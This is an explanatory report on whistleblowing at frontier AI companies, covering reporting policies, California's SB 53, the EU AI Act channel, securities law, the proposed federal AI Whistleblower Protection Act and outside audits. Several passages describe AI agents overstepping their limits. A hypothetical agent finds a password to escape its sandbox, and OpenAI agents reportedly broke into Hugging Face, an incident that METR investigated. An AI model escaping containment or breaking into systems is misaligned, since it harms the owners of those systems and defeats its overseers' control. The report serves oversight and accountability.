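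In July 2025 AIWI began calling on six companies to publish their reporting policies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. In June 2026 the table on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, still listed only OpenAI as having published, although AIWI had reported Anthropic's policy six months earlier. At the start of 2026, two of the six had published their policies, one of them only in part.

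At least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company.

AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how the cases end and how many reporters suffer retaliation. None of the six did so, according to its table. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, found that 54 percent published some statistics on whistleblowing. A company can write an excellent policy and then ignore every report, so employees would learn more from these numbers than from the policy.

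AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers, and reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on how to report. AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to or how it chose them, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how common these fears are.

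### California's required channel

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required "large frontier developers" to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

Under the text of the law on FindLaw, an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for frontier developers. The company must tell her every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

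The quarterly reports leave a record of who knew about a problem. In 2024 Sam Altman could say he had been unaware of the threat to departing employees' equity, but a director with a written report on file would find it harder to claim ignorance.

But the requirement is narrow. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Ryan Beiermeister's worries about ChatGPT's adult mode probably would not have counted as a catastrophic risk, nor would a hidden pay formula. The law requires only a "reasonable" process and does not define the word in that section.

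AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, or a separate route for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI has to provide these anyway, and may already do so, but an employee who has read only the policy would not know to expect them. AIWI reads the policy as opening the anonymous line to all employees, which would go further than the law, since the law requires it only for those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks.

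### What goes wrong inside a company

Internal reporting is common and risky. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the US securities regulator, showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95 percent involved people who had first reported internally.

The 95 percent is a share of the whistleblowers who suffered retaliation, not of everyone who reported internally. Suppose that both figures applied to the same 1,000 whistleblowers, and that 100 of them suffered retaliation. Then 95 of the 750 who reported internally would have suffered it (13 percent), compared with five of the other 250 (2 percent). The real figures describe different groups, so this sixfold gap is only a rough guide. The gap is also unsurprising, since an employer rarely punishes someone for a report it has not heard about.

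A company also decides which conversations count as raising a concern. OpenAI promises in its policy not to punish staff for concerns they raise in good faith, and lets them report to public authorities, including Congress, without telling the company. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An outside safety evaluator is a third party but not a public authority, so it is unclear whether the policy protects staff who raise concerns with one or treats this as misconduct.

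OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Another, Jasmine Wang, says that she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. The article presents the dismissals as proof that companies cannot police themselves, but the evidence is weaker than that because OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did. Still, staff who talk to evaluators for their work now have reason to ask for written permission.

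### How an anonymous inbox works

A company cannot send monthly updates to someone it cannot identify unless its channel carries messages in both directions. A typical system works like this:

1. The insider opens a web form, describes what she saw and attaches any documents. She gives no name or email address.
2. The system shows her a random code, perhaps 16 digits long, and stores the report under it. There are ten million billion such codes, so nobody will find hers by guessing. If she loses it, the staff cannot give her a new one, because they do not know whose report it is.
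3. An investigator reads the report and leaves questions in an inbox that only her code opens, such as which version of the model she tested. She comes back a few days later and answers, or declines to.
4. The investigator posts the outcome. If the company looked at the wrong test, she can point that out.

OpenAI says that its Integrity Line allows two-way communication and that the company cannot use the line's metadata to identify a reporter. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and it would not protect someone who filed a report on a work laptop that records what she types.

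A one-way letter is weaker than a two-way inbox because the recipient can't ask the writer questions. The 2022 letter about Cruise mentioned a safety report that had gone unprocessed for six months. With an inbox, California's regulator could have asked for the report's date and number, then demanded the file from Cruise. The claim is still unconfirmed. A letter writer also doesn't learn whether the company acted, which she needs to know when deciding whether to report elsewhere.

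The investigator's questions are also the main danger of a two-way system, because the answers can help identify the insider. If she says she attended a particular meeting, she may reduce the number of possible sources from 120 to 30. Even an honest investigator can accidentally ask a question that exposes her, so before answering, the insider should consider how many colleagues could give the same answer.

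### What the hotline data show

Anonymous reporting is normal in other industries. Gregory Keating, an employment lawyer, writes in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* (2026) that NAVEX gathered more than 2 million reports from over 4,000 organisations and found that about 52 percent of those in the United States were anonymous. Keating adds that anonymous reports are harder to investigate and often have a significantly lower substantiation rate (the share that investigators confirm), but does not give the rates.

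Anonymous reports can have a lower substantiation rate even if the people who make them are just as honest as named reporters. Suppose a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports, and 60 in each group are true. Investigators confirm 80 percent of the true named reports, because they can interview the reporter, but only 50 percent of the true anonymous ones. The substantiation rates would then be 48 and 30 percent. If half of the anonymous reporters returned to an inbox to answer questions, and investigators then did as well with them as with named reporters, the anonymous rate would rise to 39 percent.

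Keating sees the high share of anonymous reports as a sign of fear. That is plausible, but people may also choose anonymity because a web form offers it.

A high number of internal reports does not necessarily mean that a company has many problems. A 2020 George Washington University study covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. As AIWI quotes it, a higher volume of reports was "associated with fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits".

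The study cannot show that the reports prevented the fines. Employees who trust their managers probably report more, and the same managers may break fewer laws. Either explanation suggests that an AI company should not be reassured when its hotline receives no reports. The result is harder to apply to dangers that no law covers yet, because a company can ignore reports of them without risking a fine.

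### Regulators

The European Commission opened its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the Commission's AI Office enforces its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. People with a professional connection to a provider can report in any official EU language, attach documents and use an inbox like the one above, all without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among these people.

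The office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days and to saying within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is quick for a regulator, but an AI company can test and release a model in less time.

Three staff members receive the reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the reporter's consent before passing on anything that identifies her, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI advised the office on the channel, so its account is not independent. People outside the EU can also use the channel, although EU law would not protect them from retaliation. The office's separate complaints tool for the general public requires a name and contact details, so an insider who used it by mistake would lose her anonymity.

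Unlike any other outside recipient, a regulator can compel a developer to provide information. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself. It sent its first requests later that August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

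An insider can make an office's power to request documents far more effective by naming the file to ask for. But if the office requests exactly that file the next week, the company will suspect a tip. Requesting the same kind of document from several developers would hide the source of the tip, though the responses would take longer to read.

The office has limited capacity. Before its full powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission's page about the whistleblower tool gives no usage figures. It is also unknown whether an insider's report prompted any of the August requests.

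Under California's SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general through a hotline, and from January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised totals from these reports every year, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers in September 2026 to use her office's confidential portal.

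The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that California's agencies need specialised expertise to evaluate reports of catastrophic risk. Even an expert agency may be unable to act, because many of the most serious risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

### Support organisations

Support organisations can help an insider before she commits to reporting, though they cannot order a company to do anything. AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and gives grants towards legal defence. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets an insider anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She might ask whether it is normal to release a model after a certain kind of test failure. The experts can tell her if she has misunderstood something, although a question without confidential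 details will often get a general answer.

The matching software that Psst built with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab is a form of escrow that holds an account in trust until other people report the same thing.

Escrow helps when nobody wants to go first. Six engineers may each know that a company hid a failed test, and each may be willing to speak if one of the others does. If they sound each other out, one of them might tell a manager. Escrow lets each of them deposit an account privately, and the organisation holding the accounts approaches them only when the accounts match. Each account is also dated, which can help someone whose employer later claims that she invented the story after her dismissal.

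The depositor may not want the organisation to read her account before there is a match, and cryptography can prevent this. Callisto, an American nonprofit that matches survivors of sexual assault who name the same attacker, has used this approach. A toy version with small numbers shows how it works.

1. Independent servers help each depositor's computer turn the company's name and the type of problem into a straight line. Everyone who reports the same thing gets the same line, say *y* = 3*x* + 17, but no single server can work it out.
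2. Ana's computer locks her account with the number 17, the value of *y* where *x* is zero. It sends the organisation the locked account and one point on the line, (2, 23).
3. Many lines pass through a single point, so the organisation cannot find the key.
4. Ben reports the same problem, and his computer sends the point (5, 32). Two points fix a line. Its slope is (32 − 23) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so the key is 23 − 3 × 2 = 17, and the organisation can open both accounts.

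Escrow works badly when few people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of making a deposit. If 40 people know, a depositor has an 86 percent chance that at least one of the others will make a matching deposit. If only six know, her chance is 23 percent, and her account may stay locked while the harm continues. If nobody else knows, it will stay locked. The most serious decisions at an AI company may well involve only a handful of people, so a depositor needs a deadline after which she will try another route.

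A match also gives less protection to people in a small group. If two of the six engineers come forward together, the employer has only six people to consider. A company could also ask a loyal employee to deposit a false account to see whether the organisation reports a match. Checking that depositors work at the company would not stop this, so the organisation should question both people before telling either about the other.

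### Journalists

A journalist can't compel a company to produce anything, but publication can prompt people who can. After Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, a senator demanded the company's records. Sometimes a reporter's questions are enough to get a company to act, as when Meta removed the passages on flirting with children before any official was involved.

A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them tried and failed to use an official channel before going to the press. Insiders whose managers fixed the problem have no reason to call a newspaper, so reporters' experience shows that internal channels sometimes fail, but not how often.

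An insider who goes to the press loses control over what happens next. The reporter may find the story too technical, publish only the most dramatic part or hold it for months while looking for a second source. An error in the story can discredit a sound complaint. The insider may also lose legal protection. OpenAI warns its staff in the EU that the law protects disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

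## Which disclosures the law protects

An insider who has picked a recipient also needs to know whether her employer may lawfully punish her for the report. Her protection depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells, how well founded her belief has to be, and what she can claim if the employer retaliates. Falling short on just one of these can leave her without a remedy.

A hypothetical engineer at a California AI company tests agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. The agents run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. In three of 40 trials, an agent found a password that would have let it out. The company plans to run 1,000 agents next month, and she expects at least one to escape. Nobody has broken a law yet. She writes to a regulator, and two weeks later she gives the trial results to a journalist.

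### California's SB 53

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to be required to have an anonymous internal channel. A company becomes a frontier developer by passing the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. By late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed it, but there were probably others, since companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

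The Act gives its new protection only to a "covered employee", whom the text on FindLaw defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and the theft of a model's parameters that causes harm. The Institute thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since that work protects the parameters, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk. The definition excludes contractors, unless a court decides that someone on a long full-time contract is really an employee.

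A covered employee can report the same things as through the internal channel: a breach of the transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of these things:

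- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold concerns the size of the harm, not its probability, which can give odd results. Suppose one model has a 2 percent chance of causing $3 billion in damage, and another has a 50 percent chance of causing $900 million. The second has the higher expected damage, $450 million compared with $60 million, but only the first can count as a catastrophic risk, provided a court agrees that 2 percent is "material". Ten separate attacks costing $200 million each would not count either, because no single incident passes $1 billion.

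The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that it includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the danger or the breach, so she keeps her protection even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

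If the company punishes her, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. Under the text on FindLaw, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much harder standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can award her lawyers' fees. It can issue a temporary order, for example to keep her in her job while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. Developers may not use a contract or a company policy to prevent these reports. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

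An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees who report any breach of the law, but not those who report lawful dangers. SB 53 made this protection more useful by creating new legal duties. For example, section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports that a large frontier developer has published misleading statements about catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety framework.

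The hypothetical engineer is probably a covered employee, because testing agents for escapes is a way of assessing loss of control. An escape would also count as evading the developer's control. But if she expects an agent to break into another company's server and copy some files, SB 53 does not protect her warning as a report of danger, because that harm falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She can still report a breach if the company has promised in its framework to fix such faults before running larger tests and has already decided to skip the repair.

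Her protection does not extend to what she tells the journalist. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The interview could also weaken her claim over the first report, since the company could argue that it dismissed her for giving out confidential test results and would have done so even if she had never written to the regulator.

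### The EU directive and Article 87

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Before then, the Directive protected an insider who reported a breach of the AI Act only if it also broke a rule in one of the listed fields.

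The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and subcontractors. It also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 leaves out family members, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could strongly discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

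The report must concern a breach of the law, so a danger alone is not enough. It can also concern a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so a company that ignores them has not breached them.

The insider can go to her company or straight to an authority. She can go to the press if she has told an authority and it has not acted in the time allowed, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. She can also go to the press if telling an authority would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to work, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. In every case she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true.

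In court, a whistleblower has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. Compensation depends on national law, so the amount for the same dismissal may vary between countries.

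Suppose the engineer does the same work in Paris. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control. Going ahead with the larger test despite three near-escapes could breach that duty. The company might reply that the duty does not yet apply to an agent it has never put on the European market. If she has reasonable grounds to think the duty does apply, the directive protects her report to the EU's AI Office.

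Going to the journalist two weeks later is riskier. The office has three months to give feedback, so she cannot yet claim that it failed to act. She would have to argue that the danger is imminent, which a test planned for next month supports fairly well. Courts have had little time to decide such questions, because Article 87 has applied for only a few months.

### US securities law

American securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors, mainly through two statutes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies, and the Supreme Court has held that it also covers employees of those companies' contractors. SpaceX's staff have had this protection since the company went public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies as well.

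An AI company can break securities law without harming users. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lying to investors about test results could also break the law.

Legal protection depends heavily on who receives the report. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, Dodd-Frank has protected only people who report to the SEC. Courts can award them double back pay, which is more than Sarbanes-Oxley allows. Both statutes require only a reasonable belief that the law was broken.

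The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies even if no one has yet spoken, and the SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. An employee whose contract contains an unlimited gag clause can therefore report the clause itself. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

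The engineer's warning concerns investors only if the company has told them something about containment. If it is raising money by claiming that no agent has ever come close to escaping, her three trials are evidence of a possible fraud. She could take them to the SEC, and the company could not use her non-disclosure agreement to stop her. Dodd-Frank would not protect her if she took the same results to a state safety regulator, and neither statute protects what she tells the journalist.

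### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the main exception. No general federal whistleblower law protects private employees. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would fill much of this gap for AI.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three things:

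- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The "substantial and specific danger" standard comes from federal employee whistleblower law, which has used it for decades. It does not require a minimum number of deaths. Applied to AI, "specific" would probably require a report to identify what could go wrong and how, and "substantial" would rule out trivial harms. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would not qualify. A general warning like Jacob Coxon's about the race to superintelligence probably would not qualify either, even if he had sent it to a regulator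 instead of posting it.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the bill's wording about a failure to respond, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, however weak, as its defence. The objection is fair, though the bill softens the problem because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct amounts to a violation. The wording would cause more trouble for someone who goes to the government before her company has had a chance to respond.

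Under the bill, a developer could report misconduct to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press. If the company retaliated, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

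The bill provides for double back pay but does not mention equity, which is what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. At 57 percent, the cash part is about $240,000. If a court doubled only that part after a year out of work, the engineer would receive about $480,000 plus interest, which is less than the year's pay she lost. Courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them explicitly. They also want it to treat the withdrawal of a work visa as retaliation.

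The invented engineer would be better protected under this bill than under SB 53. Three near-escapes in 40 trials are specific, and a break-in at another company is probably substantial. If she had told her managers and they had gone ahead without changes, the bill would protect her report to a federal agency. Sayidali and colleagues make the same argument about the break-in at Hugging Face, where current law leaves it unclear whether an employee who had warned the government beforehand would have been protected. As under SB 53, the protection would end when she spoke to the journalist.

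#### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. Grassley, Chris Coons and four other senators introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the official Senate record. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. In a later letter, 22 groups urged the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office.

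In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how senators blocked several other bills this way before the election recess, including one on children's online safety. Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on November 5.

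The defence bill was also unfinished on November 17, when the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, describes lawmakers still trying to add limits on chip exports. It was therefore undecided at that date whether the final bill would include the whistleblower text. If neither bill passes before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, Grassley and Coons will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers.

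### A labelling contractor and a deceptive product

Two more invented cases give quite different results. In one, a contractor at a staffing firm rates a model's answers about chemical weapons. She discovers that the AI company left her worst ratings out of its published safety results, and she tells a government official. In the other, an engineer at a companion-app company reports that its chatbot falsely tells lonely users that a human counsellor is reading along.

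| Law | Labelling contractor | Engineer at the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 does not protect her, since she is not the developer's employee. Section 1102.5 may protect her against the staffing firm if it employs her | SB 53's danger rule does not apply, but section 1102.5 protects a report that the app breaks consumer law |
| EU directive | Protects her, because it includes workers at contractors and subcontractors | Protects her, and did so before August 2026, because consumer protection is a listed field |
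| US securities law | Protects her only if the results also misled investors | Protects her only if the company misled investors about the app |
| Proposed federal Act | Would protect her against the staffing firm, but perhaps not against the AI company | Would probably protect her, because deceiving consumers breaks federal law |

The contractor has trouble under the federal bill because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If the AI company quietly asked the staffing firm to stop giving her work, she could bring a claim against the firm, but she would have more difficulty bringing one against the AI company. Gitau and colleagues found a similar gap for researchers at independent evaluators, who may see a developer's worst test results without having any employment relationship with it.

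Such definitions can defeat many claims. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

The law protects the companion-app engineer more easily because lying to customers is already illegal. Her main risk under the federal bill is its exception for any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. That exception is hard to apply to a chatbot but easier to apply to a food delivery app with a hidden pay formula, so the engineer who found that formula might have no claim under the bill even if the formula broke federal law.

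### What anonymity does to a legal claim

An employer that does not know who made a report cannot punish that person for it. For many insiders, this protection is more useful than a right to sue, which takes years to use. But if the person is later identified, the law protects her less well than if she had signed her name.

Unlike a named whistleblower, who can produce the dated email she sent to her manager, an anonymous whistleblower who is unmasked must prove that she wrote the report and that her employer knew or suspected this before it acted. If she used an anonymous inbox, the code that opens it is good evidence that she wrote the report. It is also evidence against her if security staff find it, so it is better for a lawyer to keep it.

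A developer who disclosed anonymously may need her employer's records of its search for the source to show what it knew. If the company examined her access logs on Tuesday and dismissed her on Friday, it will have trouble claiming the timing was a coincidence. Retaliation is much harder to prove when a company lists six suspects and lays off two of them in a reorganisation three months later.

She can also lose a legal presumption if the company takes months to identify her. California's SB 497 presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Suppose she reports anonymously on January 10, the company identifies her on May 20, and it dismisses her on May 27. It dismissed her a week after learning her name but 137 days after the report, so she gets no presumption. She would get it if the 90 days ran from the date the company identified her.

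The EU directive protects anonymous reporters better. It explicitly covers people who reported anonymously and were later identified, and its presumption of retaliation has no 90-day limit.

Under SB 53, an employee can use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief, which is a stricter test. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed and have no claim under the Act. The Act also does not forbid a company to look for the source, and if the company opens the channel only to covered employees, there may be few people to suspect.

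SB 53 bans retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information, so it might not protect a colleague whom the company wrongly takes for the source. Section 1102.5 is broader and also forbids employers from punishing someone because they believe she made a disclosure.

A developer who claims a remedy usually loses whatever anonymity she still has. Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would have to notify the employer of the complaint, and a court case would normally put her name on the public record.

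### How broad the standard should be

The argument for protecting reports of danger as well as illegality is that law follows technology slowly. Bullock and Arnold give the example of music sharing. Napster appeared in 1999, and by the time courts had settled whether it was legal, new services had changed the technology enough to reopen the question, which stayed open until 2005. They also imagine a company whose new model, with a little manipulation, can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass, misdescribes its test results and releases the model.

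In 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. SB 53 has since banned large frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it might not help here, because damage in the tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold and a human attacker would be directing the model. An employee who reported the company could still have no protection, even though the danger was plain.

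The main objection to a broad standard is that it gives angry or careless employees an excuse to disclose trade secrets, because "danger" is easier to allege than a breach of a particular rule. Bullock and Arnold accept that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting such secrets. They reply that the federal bill protects only reports inside the company or to the government, so an employee who sent the files to a rival or a newspaper would have no defence under it.

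That reply works for the rival but is less complete than it looks for the government. The bill's list of recipients includes any member of Congress, and there are hundreds, each with staff. But the bill protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells an official a trade secret to report a suspected breach of law. That immunity might not apply where there is a danger but no breach. The engineer can avoid the problem by describing the three near-escapes and leaving out the agent's design.

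Companies could also worry that every disagreement about safety will become a legal dispute. Suppose ten engineers review the sandbox, nine think it is good enough, and the tenth writes to a regulator. If she later gets a poor performance review, the company may have to defend it in court, which is a real burden. The requirement of a specific danger would exclude a complaint that the company is moving too fast, which is roughly what David Robinson wrote about OpenAI. It would not exclude the tenth engineer's complaint, because she can point to a particular fault. The law should protect her because her nine colleagues could be wrong, and it only stops the company from punishing her for the disclosure. The company does not have to take her advice, and it can still discipline her for unrelated reasons if it can prove them.

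Deleting the words about a failure to respond would reduce this kind of dispute. As the bill stands, a court might have to decide whether the company's repair to the sandbox was "appropriate", which the engineers disagree about. Without those words, the court would have to decide only whether she could reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger.

Public disclosure is the hardest part to settle. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when earlier reports have produced no adequate action within a reasonable period, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or evidence being hidden. They exclude classified information. These conditions resemble the EU's. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting direct public disclosure would be unprecedented in the United States.

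A regulator can correct a mistaken report quietly, but a mistaken news story can damage an innocent company, and a published trade secret cannot become secret again. The hypothetical engineer has a month before the test. Under the proposal, a court would have to decide whether two weeks of silence from the regulator was long enough, and whether a likely escape next month was imminent. She would have to guess the court's answers before calling the journalist.

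## How insiders and outside auditors check a company

Even if a law protects the engineer who saw three near-escapes in 40 trials, someone still has to check whether she is right. An outside auditor with enough access can do this without knowing who she is. If the auditor asks the company for every containment test since the spring, her trials will be among them. The auditor can read the records, rerun the test and report the fault, and the request gives managers no reason to wonder who disclosed the problem.

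Outside auditors don't know what to ask for. Suppose a company ran 14 containment tests but gives the auditor only 12 reports. Those reports may not show that two are missing, but an engineer who remembers the other two tests can give the auditor their dates. The auditor could sometimes find the gap alone, for instance by comparing the reports with the log of computing jobs, if the company shares the log.

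The engineer could also be mistaken. The password her agent found may have already expired. If so, an auditor who can try it will clear the company much faster than an exchange of public statements would.

### Three kinds of access

Outside auditors test the model that customers use, or an early version of it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. The assessors choose their own methods, so they may find failures that the company never looked for. But they would not learn about the engineer's near-escapes, because the sandbox is part of the company's test equipment, not the product.

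In a document review, the auditor reads what the company chooses to supply, which is the method's weakness. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided five passages it had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. Such reviews can show that a company has presented itself too favourably. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data in November 2026, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development.

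An auditor who works inside a company with staff-like access can look for documents that nobody offered. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They could also rerun the engineer's test. If the true rate of near-escapes is 3 in 40, an auditor who runs 40 trials has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one. With only ten trials, the chance falls to 54 percent, so a short visit can miss a real fault even with full access.

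### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of outsiders working inside a company after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

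OpenAI gave the outside auditors more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The auditors spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

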